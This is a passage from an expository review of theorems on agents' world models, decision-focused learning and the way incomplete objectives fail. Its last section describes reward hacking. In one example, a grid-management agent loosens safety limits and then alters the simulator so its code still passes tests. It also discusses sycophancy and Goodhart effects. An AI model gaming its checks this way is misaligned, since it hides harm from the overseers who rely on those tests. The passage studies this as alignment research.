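The newer theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state and never randomizes. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete every step of a repair or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

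The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent on any goal up to depth n. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

To find the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, a researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Both require returning to s and taking action a there a fixed number of times. For the first, the agent must open with action a, and the transition to s′ must then happen at most k times. For the second, it must open with a different action, b, and the transition must then happen more than k times. The opening action commits the agent to one alternative, so the researcher repeats the test with increasing values of k and notes where the agent switches from the second to the first.

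Suppose p is 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The chance of more than two transitions is 62%, so when k is 2 the best opening is b. The chance of at most three transitions is 65%, so when k is 3 the best opening is a. The switch at 3 out of 10 points to a probability of about 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same place, because choosing the 38% option over the 62% one would reduce its chance of success by more than a third. With more attempts, the two openings have closer chances of success near the switch, so an imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, but being off by one attempt then changes the estimate less.

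Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, since each attempt takes two subgoals and the opening move is another. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives these maximum errors for a common transition and a rare one:

| Goal depth | Maximum error if p = 0.5 | Maximum error if p = 0.001 |
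|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0015 |

Even a low success rate implies considerable knowledge if the goals are long. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 1,000 still determines a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. Developers who tune an agent purely for its task will therefore also make it predictively accurate if the task includes enough long and varied goals. Training such an agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works.

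Rare transitions are an exception. In the right-hand column, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself at every depth shown, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues therefore expect imperfect agents to learn sparse models that cover the more common transitions. Such a model may be good enough for the agent's goals, but it could miss serious accidents, many of which are rare.

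### Agents that need no model

A companion theorem covers agents whose every goal is to reach one of a set of target states at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing through its choices about the size of any transition probability. It needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching the target, but not how good that chance is. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot reveal them.

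This result depends on what counts as a goal. The immediate goals in the theorem do not require the agent to weigh one outcome against another, and a short horizon removes the need for probabilities only in such cases. A surgeon who uses ADNEX also makes a single immediate choice, but needs the probability itself because patients' risk thresholds differ.

An agent with only one goal may also not need a world model. Brooks's robot Herbert took many steps to collect a can, but the theorem about general agents does not apply to it, because it always had the same job and nobody could have asked it a long series of either-or questions.

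### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

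With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents performed well on average.

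However, these agents planned with explicit models that they had learned through exploration. The experiment therefore shows that someone can recover a model from an agent that already has one. It does not test the theorem's more surprising implication, that a model-free agent acquires a model during training.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent uses the information its choices contain. A researcher could use the same procedure to extract the transition probabilities from an enormous table that lists the best opening move for every goal, although nothing in the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. For a developer who wants to check what an agent expects to happen, a model that only an outsider can decode is less useful than one that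 guides the agent's decisions.

### Chance and hidden states

Real agents often randomize and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could meet the condition by tossing a coin to choose between the two alternatives, which always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success but reveals nothing.

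Below that limit, the researcher looks for the point where the agent's most common opening move changes. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that never randomize. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the maximum error is about 0.12, compared with about 0.075 in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. A researcher can recover the probabilities from an agent that does not randomize by asking it to choose between two sequences, such as one success and two failures in a row. If p is the chance of success, these have probabilities p and (1 − p)², which are equal when p is about 0.38. A perfect agent that chooses the single success reveals that p is at least 0.38, and further choices narrow the range. The original proof combines a huge number of sequences into each goal, so this version requires much less of the agent.

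The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is because the goals in the proof have no deadline. By moving at random, the agent will eventually return to the right state often enough, and it needs knowledge only for its opening move. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent does not need to know the transition probabilities. This seriously limits the result in practice, because developers often calculate task scores from sensor readings or records. A cleaning robot that earns points when its camera detects no dirt could do well without learning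 what happens to dirt outside the camera's view.

### Agents that do well only in places

The original theorem assumes a maximum failure rate across all goals up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any maximum below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which an imperfect agent will exceed it if the agent never randomizes and acts only on its current state and goal. Small losses can compound. For example, an agent that is 99% as good as the best at one step is only about 37% as good at a goal that requires the step 100 times.

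This undercuts the idea that an agent's model must become arbitrarily accurate as its goals get longer, because imperfect agents of this kind cannot maintain the required performance. The proof does not cover agents that remember which subgoals they have completed, as many real agents do. But memory alone seems unlikely to prevent losses from compounding.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability. If they are, they certify the transition and prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

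1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is about 0.037 at depth 100, half the limit in the earlier theorem. Deeper goals can't bring it below about 0.031 unless the failure rate also falls.

A simulated maze with 625 states contained a key and a door where the agent's transitions had passed the test, and a pen and paper where they had not. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when the task was to write on the paper. An agent can have an accurate model of the places its goals depend on and a useless one elsewhere. An overall task score would not reveal this if few of the tasks involved the places it models poorly.

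An auditor using this method needs the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or past records, before certifying anything. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would look competent. An observer therefore cannot tell from behavior alone whether the agent planned badly or planned well with wrong information.

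### Changed conditions

The theorems so far concern agents that face many goals in an unchanging environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent with one goal that faces distribution shift. The agent observes some facts, makes a single decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. Then someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value. The agent is told what changed but cannot retrain.

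Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent keeps its regret low under all such changes, and under random mixtures of them, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. When regret is small, the error in these probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. If the agent has no regret, its decisions determine the model exactly.

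Their proof also looks for the point where a decision flips. Suppose a doctor has to label a patient as infected whenever infection is at least 50% likely. The doctor hears that a contaminated drip has infected a certain share of the patients in a ward, at random. If the doctor begins to apply the label just when that share reaches 37.5%, the decision implies that 20% of patients would have had the infection anyway, because

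0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5

Other changes reveal what causes what. A drug that cures an infection also brings down the fever, but lowering the fever with a different drug doesn't cure the infection. A doctor who responds correctly to news of either drug must be assuming that infection causes fever, not the reverse.

This requires more knowledge than handling many goals does. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could achieve every goal in a fixed environment while knowing only how often fever and infection occur together after each action, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know the causal direction to predict what happens when someone changes one of them directly. Richens and Everitt prove that a good approximation of the causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any utility that depends on the same variables.

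The theorem requires robustness to changes in every variable of the environment, and few real systems come close to that. Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that agents robust to fewer changes have learned part of the causal model. The theorem also fails in some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcome but not its average.

A larger gap is that the theorem covers only decisions that do not influence the utility through their effects on the environment. That includes labeling a patient but usually excludes choosing a treatment, so the theorem does not apply to the cancer center that rationed radiotherapy. Richens and Everitt think they could extend it to such cases, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

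Finally, the causal model needs to include only the variables that influence the utility. If the label leads to a course of antibiotics, but the utility counts only whether the label was right, the spread of resistant bacteria to other patients is not one of those variables. An agent could handle every change in the ward perfectly without representing that harm.

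## Comparisons of training for decisions with training for accuracy

Researchers who study planning and scheduling have compared two ways of training a model whose predictions are used to make decisions. In the traditional approach, developers train the model with a prediction loss, then pass its predictions to a program that finds the best decision. In decision-focused learning, they train it with a decision loss. Training for value equivalence, described in the previous section, applies a similar idea to agents that plan.

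### Two roads

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the field, sets out the two losses. Let c be a true cost, ĉ the predicted cost, and w(ĉ) the choice that would be cheapest if the prediction were right. Then

prediction loss = (ĉ − c)²

decision loss = true cost of w(ĉ) − true cost of w(c)

The decision loss is the regret of a single choice. Liu illustrates the difference with two routes, only one of which has an uncertain cost. To put numbers on such a case, suppose that a safe road always costs 10. A second road costs 8 in dry weather, 13 in wet weather and 30 in a storm, all equally common. A driver who knows the weather looks up a model's prediction for the second road and takes whichever road seems cheaper.

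| Weather | True cost of second road | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Wet | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Storm | 30 | 30 | 18 |

Model A is far more accurate, with an average squared error of 2.1 against 69.7 for model B. But its one error sends the driver down the safe road in dry weather, which costs 2 more than necessary, so its average regret is 0.67. Model B's cost predictions are all badly wrong, but they still lead to the right choice every time, so it has no regret.

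If the safe road's cost rises to 19, Model A leads to the best choice in all three kinds of weather, but Model B leads the driver to take the safe road in the wet, at an extra cost of 6, and the second road in a storm, at an extra cost of 11. Model B's average regret is then 5.67, although neither the second road nor the predictions have changed.

This example also shows how squared error relates to decisions. Model A's dry-weather prediction causes a wrong choice only if the safe road costs between 8 and 10.5. Regret rises from 0 to 2.5 across that range, so the total over all possible costs is ½ × 2.5², or half the squared error. The same calculation works for every prediction in the table. Squared error is therefore proportional to the average regret of a driver for whom every cost of the safe road is equally likely. If that cost ranges from 0 to 40, model A's average regret is about 0.03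 and model B's is 0.87.

### Training through a decision

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. For a decision loss, the gradient is a product of three factors:

(change in loss per change in decision) × (change in decision per change in prediction) × (change in prediction per change in parameter)

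In a choice between two roads, the middle factor is almost always zero. If model A's dry-weather prediction falls from 10.5 to 10.4, the driver still takes the safe road and the loss stays at 2. When the prediction falls below 10, the driver switches roads and the loss drops to zero. The gradient is zero on both sides of this jump and undefined at it, so the training program can't use it to work out which way to adjust the model.

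Developers get around this with a surrogate loss, a substitute whose gradient can guide training. A common one is SPO+, which Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas devised. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, describe it as a convex upper bound on the decision loss, so it is never smaller than the regret and has no false low points where training could get stuck.

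For the two roads, the SPO+ loss is zero if the prediction is on the correct side of the midpoint between the second road's true cost and the safe road's cost. Otherwise, the loss is twice the prediction's distance from that midpoint. In dry weather the midpoint is 9, so model A's prediction of 10.5 has a loss of 3. Lowering the prediction by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2, which gives the training program a direction in which to adjust the model.

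The surrogate, SPO+, can rank models differently from the loss it replaces. Model B's storm prediction of 18 leads to the right choice, but it is below the midpoint of 20, so its SPO+ loss is 4. With the safe road at 10, the average SPO+ loss is 1.33 for model B and 1 for model A, so model A ranks first even though model B has less regret. SPO+ reintroduces some pressure toward accuracy because it requires a margin around the point where the decision flips.

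Another remedy is to smooth the decision itself. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the planning problem that makes the solution shift gradually as the predictions change, as if the driver could split a journey between the roads. More smoothing makes the gradients better behaved but moves the smoothed decision further from the one the driver will actually make.

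### When the model class is wrong

Decision training has its clearest advantage when the model class is misspecified. In Liu's version of the two-route example, the uncertain cost follows a curve, but the developer fits a straight line. With the most accurate line, drivers would switch routes when a measure of travel conditions reaches 4, although the true switching point is about 1. Another line fits the data less well but puts the switching point in the right place.

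A stock-ordering problem shows both sides of the comparison. Suppose a baker loses 9 for each loaf of unmet demand and 1 for each unsold loaf. The cheapest policy is to bake enough to meet demand on 90% of days. The baker's model assumes daily demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 loaves, and it learns only the average. To meet the 90% target under this model, the baker always bakes 25.6 loaves more than the learned average.

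Suppose first that the assumption is right and average demand is 100, so the best order is 125.6. Accurate estimation, by maximum likelihood, uses the average demand over all recorded days. Decision training instead sets the average to the value that would have made past orders cheapest, which puts the order near the level that demand exceeded on one recorded day in ten. That level depends heavily on a few busy days, so it varies more from one set of records to another than the average does. After 100 days, the expected regret is about 0.5 a day with decision training and 0.2 with accurate estimation.

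Now suppose the true standard deviation is 40, which makes 151.3 the best order. With training for accuracy, the baker correctly estimates average demand at 100 but keeps ordering 125.6, which costs about 18.5 a day more than necessary, however many records the baker collects. Training for decisions leads to an estimated average of 125.6, which is too high, but adding 25.6 to it gives the best order.

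Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that this pattern is general. If the model class contains the truth and there is enough data, accurate estimation beats decision training, in that it is no more likely to exceed any given level of regret. This is because maximum likelihood makes the most precise use of a large sample when its assumptions hold. If the class is misspecified, the order reverses. The proof requires average cost to vary smoothly with the decision, so it covers the baker's order but not a choice between two roads.

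They also consider a third method, which uses no model and picks the decision that would have performed best on past data. Of the three, it does worst when the model class is correct and best when it is not. In experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, with various degrees of misspecification, the methods ranked as predicted when samples were large, and smaller samples showed similar trends.

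The 2023 theorem has an awkward feature, which is that the ranking flips as soon as the class is even slightly wrong. Since nearly every real model is slightly wrong, this would seem to settle the matter for decision training. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, replace the sudden flip with a gradual change. Their main measure of misspecification is

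δ = expected cost using the most accurate model in the class − expected cost using the model in the class that gives the best decisions

Both terms assume unlimited data and use the true process to calculate the cost. For the baker, δ is 0 when the true standard deviation is 20 and about 18.5 when it is 40. Because a class can be wrong without affecting the decision, the proofs also need a second measure, B₀. It limits how much the quantities that govern estimation error can change when the closest models in the class replace the true process.

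Elmachtoub and colleagues then split regret into three parts. As the number of observations n grows, the first part does not shrink, the second shrinks as 1/√n, and the third shrinks as 1/n. Training for decisions does at least as well as training for accuracy on the first two parts, whatever the model class. Training for accuracy does better on the third part when the model class is correct or nearly so, and this advantage can outweigh the other two parts when data are scarce.

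If the true standard deviation of demand is 22 rather than 20, for example, δ is only about 0.28 a day. Accurate estimation then has lower expected regret until the baker has roughly 120 days of records, after which decision training does. A developer can't calculate δ without knowing the true process, but can compare the costs of both methods on data kept out of training.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) varied the misspecification by fitting a linear model with every method while the true relationship ranged from linear to a fourth-degree curve. Least squares, which minimizes squared error, deteriorated the most as the curve became more complex. A variant of SPO+ that allows for uncertainty in its predictions made the best decisions on every curved relationship, although it predicted less accurately than ordinary SPO+ throughout.

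### Scheduling a battery

Researchers have tested decision training on electricity scheduling since 2017, when Priya Donti, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter published a way to pass gradients through the optimization step. A recent successor, *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026), models a small power system at the Politecnico di Milano with solar panels, a battery, electric-car charging and a grid connection.

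Each day, one neural network forecasts the next day's demand and another forecasts solar output. A planning program treats the forecasts as certain and fixes the battery's schedule. On the day, the system makes up any difference by trading with the grid. If it reaches the limit on imports, some demand goes unmet, and each unmet kilowatt-hour incurs a charge of €4, compared with an average purchase price of €0.23.

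The plan must match supply to forecast demand, so a small change in the forecast can change the schedule slightly, whereas a choice between two roads either stays the same or switches completely. This lets the training program calculate useful gradients. It first trains each network on squared error, because decision training is unstable when the initial predictions are very poor, and then switches to the real operating cost.

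The researchers trained on 400 days of data, 80 of which they reserved for deciding when to stop, and tested on another 64. These are the results with a grid connection of 40 kilowatts:

| Forecasts | Average error, demand (kW) | Average error, solar (kW) | Total cost (€) | Unserved demand (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained for accuracy | 1.95 | 0.47 | 1,887 | 20.4 |
| Demand trained for decisions, solar for accuracy | 2.41 | 0.47 | 1,818 | 0 |
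| Both trained for decisions | 2.41 | 0.50 | 1,815 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1,755 | 0 |

Training for decisions made the demand forecasts 24% less accurate but cut the total cost by 3.8%. It removed more than half of the regret, which is the extra cost compared with having perfect forecasts. Nearly all the gain came from the demand forecasts. Saleptsis and colleagues attribute this gain to the lopsided penalties, which train the network to avoid underestimating demand. When they reduced the grid connection to 18 kilowatts, which left the system less able to correct a bad schedule, the saving rose to 30.6%.

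The alternative in this comparison was a single-number forecast, which the planner treated as certain. This is a serious disadvantage when errors in one direction cost much more than errors in the other. Liu points out that a correct average is enough for the best decision when total cost is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities, but usually not otherwise. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) describes the same problem in power dispatch, where shortages cost far more than surpluses, so the cheapest commitment is more cautious than the average forecast.

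A developer could instead forecast the probability of each level of demand and let the planner decide how much caution the penalties justify. Saleptsis and colleagues did not test this option, so their result favors decision training only over accurate single-number forecasts. The Truth strategy in the evolutionary theorem had a similar weakness because it acted on a single best guess.

### Mixing the two losses

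Developers can combine the two losses, most simply in a weighted sum. But Jeon and colleagues found that the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than that of the decision loss, because the decision loss is nearly flat in most places. If the prediction gradient is 100 times larger, an equally weighted sum trains the model almost entirely for prediction. In a budget allocation problem, the two gradients also usually pointed in conflicting directions.

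Their method first scales both gradients to length 1, giving directions u_pred and u_dec. It then updates the model in the direction

α × u_pred + u_dec

with a step size based on the geometric mean of the original lengths, which would be 10 in this example. In one version, α stays at 1, so the update always points halfway between the two directions. In the other, α shrinks toward zero as training goes on. Accuracy then guides the early steps, when the predictions are poor and the decision gradient is unreliable, and decisions take over later. The method reached lower regret with steadier training on three test problems. For the version with equal weights, Jeon and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where no small change would improve both losses at once.

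*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a mixed loss for digital twins, which are virtual models of real systems. A doctor might use one to simulate a patient under several treatment plans and compare the outcomes. Amad and van der Schaar use two diabetes simulators to illustrate how a model with lower average error can lead to a worse decision. The simulator with the lower average error ranks a plan that adapts the insulin dose below plans with constantly high or low doses. The other correctly ranks the adaptive plan first, because its errors do not move predicted blood sugar into or out of the healthy range.

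Their training objective is

(1 − λ) × simulation loss + λ × ranking loss

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. The ranking loss penalizes the twin for putting pairs of plans in the wrong order, and counts a pair more heavily when the plans differ more in value. Since nobody knows the plans' true values, a separate program estimates them from past records. The simulation loss keeps the simulated histories realistic enough for a person to inspect. In a set of simulated control tasks, the method cut decision regret by more than half while raising squared error by 17%. The benefit extended to policies that had played no part in training.

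The ranking loss is only as reliable as the estimated values it uses. Amad and van der Schaar argue that errors in these estimates tend to cancel when the program compares two plans, but an error that favors one plan over another would carry over into the twin. They also prove that if no model in the class matches reality, the most accurate one ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward function. The argument applies whenever the model is wrong somewhere, so it applies equally to a twin trained for one reward and then used for another.

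### Objectives that change

When the safe road became more expensive, model B had trouble because it was being reused for a new objective. A developer can respond to such a change by continuing to train the model. Capitaine and colleagues study a setting where the data and the costs both change over time. In each round, a decision-maker sees some information, predicts the costs, makes a choice, learns the true costs and updates the model.

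They propose two algorithms. They bound how far the first algorithm's total cost can exceed that of the best fixed model for the whole period, and how far the second's can exceed that of the best model for each round, which is a harder standard. If the best options are rarely almost tied and their other assumptions hold, the total excess grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess shrinks. On a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit), the algorithms beat versions of prediction training and SPO+ that also updated in each round.

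This is progress toward Bakin's idea of continuous learning, but it requires the decision-maker to learn the full costs after every round, as if the driver found out each evening what both roads would have cost. Most drivers learn only about the road they took. A driver with model B also makes some bad choices before the model adjusts to the new price, while a driver with model A chooses correctly on the first day.

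Decision-focused data collection can make a change of objective even harder to handle. Liu recommends gathering observations near the point where the decision switches, because observations elsewhere improve the predictions without affecting the choice. In the two-route example, this means concentrating on travel conditions between 0 and 2, out of a full range of 0 to 8. This saves effort as long as the other route's cost stays the same, but if that cost changes, the new switching point may lie where the developer has hardly any data.

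### The cost function as a given

All of these comparisons assume that the cost or reward function is correct. Elmachtoub and colleagues assume a known cost function in both papers, and Amad and van der Schaar assume a known reward function. The experiments measure success by the same costs or rewards used in decision training, so they can show that decision training serves a given objective better, but not whether that objective is right.

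In the battery study, the advantage of decision training depends on a single entry in that function, the €4 charge for each unserved kilowatt-hour. The forecasts trained for accuracy left 20.4 kilowatt-hours unserved, which added €81 to their total cost. Without that charge, their schedules would have cost €1,805, about €10 less than the schedules from decision training. The decision-trained forecasts therefore do better only if an unserved kilowatt-hour is valued at more than about €0.50.

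The researchers chose the figure of €4, and the training could not check it. Drivers who return to an uncharged car may well put the cost higher. If the figure is wrong, the decision-trained networks need retraining, but the forecasts trained for accuracy do not, because they never depended on it. The theorems also don't protect against a cost function that leaves out a harm altogether, because regret then leaves it out too.

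## Theory of objectives that leave something out

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have long studied scores that omit something important. A system tuned to such a score can get better at its task by using up things the score doesn't count. Mathematical models of this problem show when it happens and how bad it can get, and they help show whether a more accurate world model would prevent it.

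### Four goods, two of them scored

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that acts for that person. The person can describe only some of the attributes, so the robot pursues a proxy objective that counts those and ignores the rest. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they score only revenue and engagement. To put numbers on this, suppose that the site has 100 units of its users' attention to divide, and that each attribute is worth the square root of the units devoted to it. Each extra unit then adds less than the one before:

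true value = √revenue + √engagement + √variety + √well-being

score = √revenue + √engagement

The site starts with a simple chronological feed, which is good for variety and well-being. The recommendation program then shifts attention toward the two scored attributes:

| Units each for revenue and engagement | Units each for variety and well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.32 | 18.97 |
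| 25 | 25 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.65 | 18.97 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, so designers who checked the early results would conclude that the score was working. By the third row the score has doubled, but the true value is back where it started. The true value then falls to 14.14 while the score keeps rising.

The true value ends at 14.14 whichever two attributes the designers score. If they score three of the four, it ends at 17.32, still below the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the robot settles into a final state, every unscored attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could convert a little more of it into a scored attribute.

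Optimizing an incomplete objective does not always leave people worse off. If the site had started with 97 units for revenue and one for each of the other attributes, the true value would have been 12.85, and optimizing even the two-attribute score would have raised it to 14.14.

### When the loss has no limit

The loss in this example is limited because attention cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when an incomplete score can do unlimited damage. It assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that more of any attribute uses up resources, and that the robot pursues its score as far as it can go. Then, for any level of true value, however low, the robot eventually pushes the true value to that level or below if two conditions hold:

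- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of achievable states with at least a given true value is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every value.
- At least one unscored attribute can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns help satisfy the compactness condition. As an attribute grows, the value gained per unit of resources has to shrink toward zero, so that trading other things for more of it eventually loses more value than it gains.

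Replacing the square roots in the example with natural logarithms removes the limit on the loss. The true value starts at about 12.0, falls to 7.8 when variety and well-being have one unit each, and falls to −6.0 when they have a thousandth of a unit each. Each further thousandfold cut in both lowers it by another 13.8. This describes food better than it describes variety on a website. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite King Midas, who starved after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold.

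The theorem applies to systems that can reduce the unscored attributes. ADNEX only estimates the risk that a tumor is malignant, so its developers could tune it indefinitely without using up a hospital's other resources. An agent that controls budgets or machinery has many more ways to use them up.

The robot in the model has exact information about how resources turn into attributes, so the result does not depend on false beliefs. The robot depletes the unscored attributes because keeping them does not raise its score.

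### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general idea that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what people care about once they start aiming at it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks options differently from the true objective. A score that was always half the true value would therefore be harmless. The website's score is misspecified because it ranks the last row of the table highest when that row is the worst.

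David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional variant comes from chance. If a test measures quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, systems that score 10 points above average are typically only 5 points better than average. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it, as on the website. In the causal variant, someone changes a measure without changing what it indicates, as when a drug lowers a fever but leaves the infection. In the adversarial variant, someone deliberately exploits the measure.

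*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results showing that the harm selection does depends partly on how common extreme errors are. If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, choosing the highest scorer still works well. As extreme errors become relatively more common, a top score indicates quality less reliably, and selection eventually becomes useless. In some cases further selection lowers the expected quality, as could happen if the tricks that inflate a score also damage the product.

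A score can also fail by rewarding a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on its way to a valuable goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100 points, and the agent must then spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 points per step. If the developers mistakenly give 5 points for each step in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever and never reaching the goal, even though the mistake is only a twentieth of the goal's value and the score is correct everywhere else.

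### How much a safe score would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much developers would have to tell an extremely capable agent about their preferences to make its score safe to maximize. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. The score depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

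They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A result counts as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. To stay above it, the score must contain at least

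D / p

bits of information about the developers' preferences. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is above the value of pursuing an arbitrary score. If the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary score yields about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the developers would have to supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

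The number is large because any one safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the developers need to list enough alternatives to include one that the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues expect the figures for real cases to be far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

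These estimates depend on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. But people's preferences follow patterns, since someone who objects to poisoning one river will object to poisoning the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement stays high if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. The groups are still assumed to be independent, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that can generalize from one kind of harm to another.

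The paper's account of how disaster happens is more persuasive than the size of its estimate. In its example, an agent manages the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Only a competent agent could do this, because it requires a good understanding of the grid and the tests.

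Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do better than an uninformed one, even with a score that contains little information. In practice, developers limit agents by stopping training early or keeping them close to an earlier version. Both methods can be seen as restricting how much an agent learns about its environment. A more accurate world model can therefore make the results worse when the score is incomplete. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable limit exists, and developers would still have to find it. On the website, they would have to know to stop at equal shares, although they could not tell from the score that the results were about to get worse.

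### Evaluators who cannot check everything

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cares about nothing except its score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for an agent that has partly absorbed its developers' goals. It has limited effort to divide among several aspects of quality, and the evaluator checks only some of them. The agent behaves as if each aspect had the weight

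λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behavior. Suppose that two aspects matter equally, the evaluator checks only one, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split is 50–50. With λ at 0.5, the unchecked aspect gets 20% of the effort, and with λ at 0.9 it gets 1%. Wang and Huang prove that unchecked aspects always get less than the ideal amount when every aspect gets some effort. The formula also predicts too much effort on anything the evaluation overvalues, such as pleasing the user, which is how they explain sycophancy.

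The problem of objectives that leave something out is expected to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have 55 aspects to check (one per tool and one per pair), and 100 tools have 5,050. An evaluator that can check five aspects per tool would cover 91% of the aspects for 10 tools but only about 10% for 100.

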